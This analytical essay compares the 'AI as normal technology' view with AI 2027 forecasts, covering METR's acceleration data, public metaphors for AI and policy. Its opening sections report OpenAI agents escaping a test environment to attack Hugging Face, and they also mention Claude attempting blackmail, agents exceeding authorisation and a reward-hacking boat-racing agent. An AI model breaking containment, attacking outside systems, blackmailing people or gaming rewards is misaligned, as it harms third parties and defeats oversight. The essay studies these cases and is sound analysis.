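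Others see these incidents as the kinds of failures in configuration, security and oversight that institutions have learned to manage. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She also thinks talk of autonomy benefits OpenAI by shifting responsibility away from the company and making its products seem powerful.

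Harmful software has spread further than its author intended before. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, gives the example of the Morris worm, a small program that a graduate student released in 1988. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and many failed under the load. The response included creating a permanent computer emergency team. The comparison is useful but limited, because the worm repeated methods that its author had programmed into it, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws.

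This difference also makes carelessness a less complete explanation. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' capability. The routine had been safe enough for years and became unsafe when the models improved. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the phrase "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that he argued were almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems.

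The two sides mostly accept the same facts and disagree about whether better controls would work next time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is good evidence for Khlaaf's side, although it is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. The monitoring also depends on an agent's written reasoning continuing to reveal what the agent is doing.

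The agents defeated an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested, but the company hadn't switched on its other protections, so the attack wasn't a fair test of well-run controls. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written before the incidents, argues that control won't be enough unless the systems are also aligned. The events of July show that agents can defeat a weak set of controls. This is a reason to worry about stronger agents, but it doesn't prove that strong controls will fail.

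### How the proponents responded

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security experts that OpenAI neglected known precautions, which they think would have prevented the attack. But they deny that securing AI agents is a solved problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and to invest in better methods of control, usable tools and organisational rules that ensure staff apply them. They expect companies to achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment.

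They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would grow, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking. With the first admission, they largely accept the objection that an AI system can cause harm before anyone deploys it widely. The second is probably more damaging to their argument, because their original optimism about accidents relied on companies having good reasons to prevent them.

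Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents also support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, so society had time to respond. This is a fair description of the known cases, but the record contains only agents that somebody noticed, and OpenAI needed more than seven weeks to understand the signs it first saw in May. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will now change their behaviour, and treat this as a test of their framework.

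In a May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi called it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They returned to the subject in *The Economist* in October. *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* compares AI agents to the singers of epic poems, who recombined stock characters and situations at each performance instead of memorising their verses. A language model has absorbed such stories along with a huge amount of practical knowledge, and it can act the stories out when developers connect it to tools.

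On this account, the agent that resumed the attack after the "GO" message had moved into a different story. Shalizi and Farrell also mention an earlier case in which Claude tried to blackmail people, and Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil. They think asking a model to play a hacker makes it even harder to keep the model virtuous.

The storybook comparison explains the agents' language and sudden changes of direction well, but it explains less well why attempts to probe the test environment became more common during training, when rewards were changing the model's behaviour. The comparison is also not meant to be reassuring. Shalizi had earlier compared fear of uncontrollable AI to nightmares about feral library catalogues, but he and Farrell now write that the myths people are creating "are becoming the original sources of their own behaviour". Farrell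 (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, still denies that AI is becoming an individual intelligence. Supporters of the cultural view can therefore keep it despite the incidents, but only if they accept that a cultural technology can act on the world in ways nobody chose.

### Pauses and investigations

OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and mandatory monitoring for its stronger models during training and tests that involve tools. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In July, eight days passed between the start of the attack and the first alert that led OpenAI to its agents.

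OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its later statement *Path to Astra*. By 25 September it had announced a wider pause, covering training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the wider pause to an agent that had reached an outside chatbot during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

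Three days later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI lost time and money through these decisions, which is some evidence that companies will respond to incidents. But OpenAI chose the pauses itself and decides when to end them.

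Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the Hugging Face attack. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who call the agents rogue may supply the company's defence, and want the inquiries to examine how managers set up the tests and what those managers decided.

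## Forecasts of how long AI will stay normal

People built and trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The normal-technology view faces a harder test if AI systems take over that work, because each system could help produce a better one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen at a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI systems learn to do all the company's programming, then speed up its research, and become superintelligent during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race to build better AI continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows.

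In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note clarifying that 2027, the year in the title, was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. A median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to each year after that. The most likely single year is 2027, but the total doesn't reach 50% until 2030.

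### The reply to the normal-technology essay

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful ones. A hospital may take years to decide whether to buy a program that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this use as adoption rather than diffusion.

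The group's argument about who needs to adopt AI is stronger, because it makes slow adoption elsewhere largely irrelevant. In the scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use the models and can use a new one in their own research immediately. The group thinks that if this research produced a superintelligence, a company could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

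The two sides also disagree about how much experience an AI system needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to how inefficiently current systems learn from data, and says future systems may learn better. The comparison shows that learning to drive need not take two decades, although it is a little unfair because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move.

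Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that the role of automation in AI research would grow gradually, without a sudden moment of self-improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that continuous growth can still be very fast.

In his October 2025 speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark objected to the idea that AI is just a tool. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark thinks that people who look closely at AI will instead find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

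Clark's main reason for calling AI systems creatures is that developers grow them more than they design them, and can't fully explain or predict the result. He recalls a 2016 OpenAI program that never finished the race in a boat-racing game because it could score more by driving in circles, hitting walls and catching fire. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether the models are conscious. If so, it rests on how hard they are to predict and control. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't make them creatures, since markets are also hard to predict and control. His claim that AI systems had begun to improve parts of their successors with increasing autonomy is more relevant to forecasting.

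### What both sides agreed in November 2025

The two sides then published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of its authors had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

They agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", which they define as AI that at least matches top humans at virtually everything, including learning and adapting to new situations. Until then, when AI takes over one task, people will probably be able to move to another. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives within the next decade, it will not be normal, and the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

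Much of this follows from the definition, because a system that learns every new task as well as the best people could also take over the tasks that displaced workers move to. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which weakens the first agreement.

Both sides also consider alignment unsolved and think current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They agree that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because people outside the company developing the AI could not oversee it or coordinate a response.

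Their remaining disagreement is about what most limits AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require feedback from the real world as well as laboratory work, and that this would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the main limit is inside the laboratory, and expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

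Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even a million automated researchers in a laboratory would have to wait for customers, clinical trials and reports of what goes wrong in use. Kokotajlo's side expects that the researchers would soon find ways to learn much more from much less data.

### How the shared predictions have fared

The table compares five predictions from the joint statement with the evidence from late 2026.

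| Shared prediction | Evidence in late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI may saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Near-perfect scores on several of the hardest tests | Ahead of schedule in places |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work autonomously for long periods | Long tasks completed in METR's tests, but frequent human help in practice | Unclear |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Agents still exceed their instructions, and average scores hide rare failures | Too early to judge |
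| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Proofs of open mathematical problems and a disputed finding in biology | Probably wrong for mathematics |
| Automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | A doubling of Anthropic's pace, by METR's estimate | In doubt |

The clearest case of saturation is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Other benchmarks are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions.

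Both sides predicted that AI would saturate benchmarks, so saturation doesn't favour either. They disagree about how far high benchmark scores are from useful work. Both also made the prediction about scientific discovery, which is awkward for them. They could defend it by stressing the word "independently", since people still set up the work, but this is getting harder to argue in mathematics.

### Time horizons

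METR measures what a model can do as a length of work instead of a percentage. It records how long skilled people take on each task, then tests how often a model succeeds. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

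A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and a model may finish it much sooner. Extrapolation is also very sensitive to the growth rate. METR's horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days since 2024 in its January table. Later estimates of the doubling time, including the AI Futures Project's, were about four months. In a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 52 hours if it doubled every seven months, 128 hours if every four months and 275 hours if every 89 days.

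The AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizon alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that benchmarks leave out the messiness of real work. He compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter horizons in the companies' data. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. These data are better evidence about ordinary work than a benchmark is, but staff may give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, which would hide some of its improvement.

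### AI in AI research

Whether AI can automate AI research is the deciding issue in the dispute, because if it can, most of these measures could soon be out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models.

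Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued in July that research doesn't increase in proportion to code. Engineers' other work limits the gain, as it does for programmers elsewhere. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, producing eight times as much code allows at most twice as many completed projects. Each project must then contain at least four times as much code, and much of the extra code may have little value.

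In *Research acceleration*, published in September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

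Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they suggest that agents' engineering and research judgement are not improving at the same pace.

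### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In November, METR published a more direct measurement of progress, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one.

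METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The pace of progress rose by 90%, and 80% of that increase is 72 percentage points, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

These figures warrant caution. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Most of the tests also have clear answers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the change.

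Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He may be right, but without the details, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is the most important question.

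Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its small sample. Another reason for doubt is that programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

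Anthropic defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the company has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. If she is right, the joint statement's prediction that partial automation would not speed up research dramatically has already proved wrong at one company.

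### Whether the acceleration will continue

Once the pace of progress has doubled, it will keep rising only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. In the following invented example, each generation of AI takes 50% more work than the last.

| Generation | Time needed without AI | Time if AI's speed-up grows slowly (2×, 2.4×, 2.9×) | Time if it doubles (2×, 4×, 8×) |
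|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 18 months | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 27 months | 9.4 months | 3.4 months |

Progress starts at twice the unaided pace in both cases, but slows in one and accelerates in the other. METR's estimate mainly describes the first row, so it is consistent with both cases. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion. Its interviews suggest that researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

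Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, thinks the debate confuses using AI to improve AI with letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight, which he considers a bad idea. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he uses "weak recursion" for the common situation in which a technology is a key input into its own production.

In a September note about Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argued that automating tasks is not the same as faster progress, and that neither is the same as an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people do the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. Researchers might produce more while science as a whole slows down, especially if they all use similar models and get similar ideas.

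METR's report, published about six weeks later, counts against part of this argument because it found faster progress along with the automation. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, where Narayanan would most expect AI to do well. His claim that people will remain a bottleneck is still open. He also accepts that a loop with no people in it could upset the balance between human and machine control.

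### Current forecasts and earlier errors

Forecasters use several milestones that are easy to confuse. An *automated coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

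| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 |
| The same three, November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
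| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029. The August update shows how such a date can depend on a few rough inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times their speed without AI, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

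Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speed-up was 1.04. With that figure, the extra speed has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes about 8.9 doublings and moves the date to 2030. The difference between the two starting figures is hard to measure, but it changes the forecast by about two years.

METR's report then surprised the forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

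Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also haven't established why their main model was wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

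The group has also graded *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%. In November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. It also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects, which had not happened. As in his 2021 predictions, Kokotajlo did better on the technology than on its social effects.

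The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for the strong forecasters. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (half of 80%).

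Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts of the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. An AI system could be a superhuman AI researcher and still do badly in other jobs, but top-expert-dominating AI must be good at nearly everything and beat even the best people. Timing explains some of the rest, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's investigation. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

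The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. If a superhuman AI researcher doesn't appear in 2027, it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the companies held back.

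## How the descriptions shape opinion and policy

Governments, schools and companies have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check these forecasts. Their decisions may depend partly on what they think AI is. Researchers have begun to study how people describe AI and whether the description matters.

### What Americans compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024. The sample matched the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors, which they sorted into 20 groups, first with software and then by hand.

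People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Only 0.5% called it a thief. Some answers resembled scholars' descriptions. One person wrote that AI predicts the next word without understanding, and another compared it to a copy machine. About 14% of the answers compared AI to a search engine or a library, which fits Gopnik's view quite well.

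Over the period, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer, a search engine or a mirror, and more likely to compare it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Cheng and colleagues identified these metaphors by using a language model to compare the probability of a sentence such as "He is a teacher" with that of "It is a teacher". This method counts everyone who calls AI a teacher, including people who only mean that it explains things well, so the rise is better evidence of the words people choose than of what they believe.

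The metaphors also helped to predict trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, AI use and survey date explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. The 20 metaphors added 3 percentage points, and scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added another 6. Each person answered only once, so the data can't show whether people trust AI because they picture a helpful assistant, or picture an assistant because a chatbot has helped them.

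People who use friendly metaphors for AI may still disapprove of its effects on society. Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I’ll take my iPod (if I can find it)* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 40% of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively and 16% positively, while 63% thought it was advancing too quickly.

### Whether wording changes opinions

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes public opinion of it. Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them", with the rest of the content the same. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible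 for harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

Among the 815 people in the final sample, the human-like wording made little or no difference to opinions. A separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially, so one sitting was enough to change opinions.

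This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few words like "think" quickly mislead readers. It doesn't rule out an effect from years of exposure, and the experiment changed phrases within a text, not the whole comparison. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to support rehabilitation than people who read about it as a "beast". Each metaphor suggests a remedy, treatment for the virus and a cage for the beast. Calling AI a library or a new species is more like using one of these metaphors than like changing a verb, so it might have a larger effect.

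### Tools, coworkers and blame

Anthis and colleagues studied how people in the AI industry choose their descriptions. They conducted 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets. They found three main disputes, over how to build AI, what kind of thing it is, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

In the second dispute, people mostly placed AI somewhere on a line from tool to coworker. Some researchers treat the user's control and the machine's autonomy as separate questions, but people in the dispute tended to merge them. A cultural technology such as a library or a market has no obvious place on that line, which may be why some people hear the term as "only a tool".

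People tended to find a description convincing when it fit their existing attitudes. Optimists liked the idea that new abilities "emerge" as models grow, as water suddenly freezes. Critics of hype favoured "stochastic parrots", and one interviewee called the word "coworker" a "marketing ploy". Anthis and colleagues call such phrases resources because they convey a whole argument quickly. Someone who says "stochastic parrot" suggests that a model is unreliable and understands nothing, without having to defend either claim.

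Several interviewees also used the tool description to decide who was to blame. They said that an AI system can't be biased, only its data can, or that responsibility lies with whoever gives the orders. One had sat on a large international organisation's ethics committee, which broke up without agreeing on any standard, partly because its members couldn't make AI into a moral agent. Calling AI an agent can cause the opposite problem, as Nguyen and colleagues warned about the word "rogue". A company could use either description to avoid blame, so a liability rule shouldn't depend on which one is right.

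Messages also lose their qualifications as they spread. Someone may warn that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation, while investors remember only that it is coming. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of slowing AI down. Sam Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues stress that their study can't establish what effects descriptions have. They recruited interviewees through LinkedIn events, and their material is all in English and mostly American.

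### Comparing one property at a time

"AI is the new electricity" can mean that most industries will use AI, that its benefits will take decades, or that governments should regulate it like a utility. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the third. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it, so electricity regulators can concentrate on price, safety and reliable supply, but two language models may give different answers to the same medical question.

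Qadri and colleagues propose replacing such broad analogies with an account of where in human activity each technology acts, what principle it uses to organise things there, and what mechanism it works by. They then distinguish between effects that follow from the mechanism and effects that depend on people's choices. For example, printing made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on translations and on princes who protected the reformers.

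One of their cases compares a library catalogue with a language model. Both help people find information, but a catalogue points to a source, while a model generates an answer. Suppose a government treats chatbots as catalogues and requires them to name a source for every answer. A tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give:

1. The catalogue directs the tenant to the housing law, where the tenant reads that the answer is two months.
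2. The chatbot draws on patterns from the current law, an older version and forum posts from another country. It answers "one month" and adds a link to the current law.

The chatbot has named a source, as the rule requires, but its answer didn't come from that source. The rule suits catalogues because a reader has to open the source to learn anything, whereas a tenant who asks a chatbot may never open the link.

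Qadri and colleagues suggest that models used for important purposes should only search and summarise a fixed collection that others can check. They accept that people can dispute which effects are unavoidable. For example, a model's claims may be hard to trace because of statistical training, or partly because companies choose not to publish their data or study their models more closely. The method is useful because it makes this disagreement specific, though the paper doesn't test whether officials who use the method write better rules.

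### Whether "normal" means inevitable

Watters objects to the word "normal" because she thinks it places AI in a story where technology always moves towards progress. In her November 2026 talk, she points out that Narayanan and Kapoor earlier wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and asks what changed. Either AI began to work as advertised, which she denies, or people got used to false claims. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America. If he was right, automation was never a neutral step forward, and people could have chosen differently.

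People can also refuse AI now. In *Present Company Excepted*, Watters (2026) says it is speculation to call generative AI "here to stay" and cites school districts that have paused or banned it. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, Paris (2026) asks why companies have to push AI on people if it is inevitable, and notes that users struggle to turn it off in email and search engines.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they mean something quite different by "normal", a possibly transformative tool that people can control. Watters grants that they adopted the term to oppose hype and predictions of doom. Societies have given up normal technologies before, including leaded petrol and asbestos insulation, so calling a technology normal does not imply that it is inevitable or acceptable.

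Her objection is stronger as a criticism of emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages mainly explain what makes AI spread quickly or slowly, so a school's decision never to use AI can look like a mere delay. Some readers do find the argument reassuring. A review of *AI Snake Oil* on the legal site Jotwell calls it good news that society won't need radical responses if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. An experiment like Hou and colleagues' could test whether the word "normal" itself makes people more accepting of AI, which is still an open question.

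### The name "super intelligence"

The American government has moved towards the opposite vocabulary. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and that he argued for using this name instead of "artificial intelligence". Days later, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The government used the same term for planned talks with China, which the Chinese statement called an "AI Dialogue".

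People who fear superintelligence usually cite it as a reason to slow down or stop, while Trump presented it as a prize in a race. The accord is voluntary and, despite its dramatic name, covers ordinary corporate governance measures: internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Sinha thinks the terms "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" both mislead. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from cybernetics, a rival field. The name has encouraged people to compare software with human minds ever since. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, later called intelligence a "suitcase word" because it covers many processes, such as perception, planning and learning. Adding "super" leaves unclear which of these a system performs better than people. Sinha also criticises talk of "rogue" agents for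 dramatising failures of computer security.

The criticism of both names is persuasive, but Sinha's replacement has problems too. Sinha calls a language model a text-prediction engine with no concept of truth, because the same operation produces its true and false statements. But that could be so even if something inside the model distinguishes the two. The experiments on Claude's internal activity also found calculations that describing the model only as a text predictor would leave out.

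### From a description to a law

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare how two organisations and one investor imagine AI's future. They examine one text from each:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and wants an international "off switch" for its development.
- The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem, and treats regulation as an obstacle.
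- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) focuses on harm to marginalised communities, and wants them to help decide what researchers build, including whether to build it at all.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their remedy. This seems too harsh, since almost anyone who gives a warning says that something bad will happen unless people act. By defending refusal, DAIR also makes clear that people have a choice. And one text per group is a small basis for conclusions about whole movements.

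Oldenburg and Papyshev look for similar assumptions in policy. For example, a 2023 American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models needed extra oversight. They interpret this as assuming that more computing power means more danger, but officials may simply have wanted something they could measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't explain how such ideas reach policymakers, and they recommend interviewing the people involved.

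A survey can show that people who describe AI in a certain way favour certain laws, and a text study can find the same assumption in an essay and a law, but neither can show that the description caused the law. Politicians may also choose a description that suits a policy they already have. Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2025, well before he adopted the term "super intelligence", so the term can't explain that order. Drafts, minutes and interviews with officials would be better evidence of what influenced policy.

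### Whether to restrict open models

The question of open models, whose weights anyone can download, shows how each description draws attention to different measures.

| Description | What matters about an open release | Measure it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of mind | Nobody can recall the copies | Licences or bans for the most capable models |
| Prediction | Predictions become cheaper for everyone | Liability for the people who act on them |
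| Compression | The weights may contain copied books | Tests for memorised text, and licences from authors |
| Cultural and social technology | More people can shape how knowledge spreads | Support for varied models, and payment for writers |
| Normal technology | Attackers and defenders both get a useful tool | Cautious support, with investment in resilience |

None of these measures follows from the description alone. Someone who expects superintelligence may fear one company controlling it more than its open release, and someone who considers AI a normal technology may still support a temporary restriction.

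People who disagree about restrictions can still support some of the same measures. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group jointly endorsed transparency, audits and more expertise in government. MIRI and DAIR might support a ban on the same system, MIRI because it could escape human control and DAIR because it harms people now.

Audits and government expertise appeal to opposed camps because they are useful before anyone knows which description is right. An auditor could check whether an open model reproduces whole novels, whether it can break into a hospital's network, and whether it tries to do so unprompted. But auditors have limited time and money, so the camps may disagree again about what to test first.
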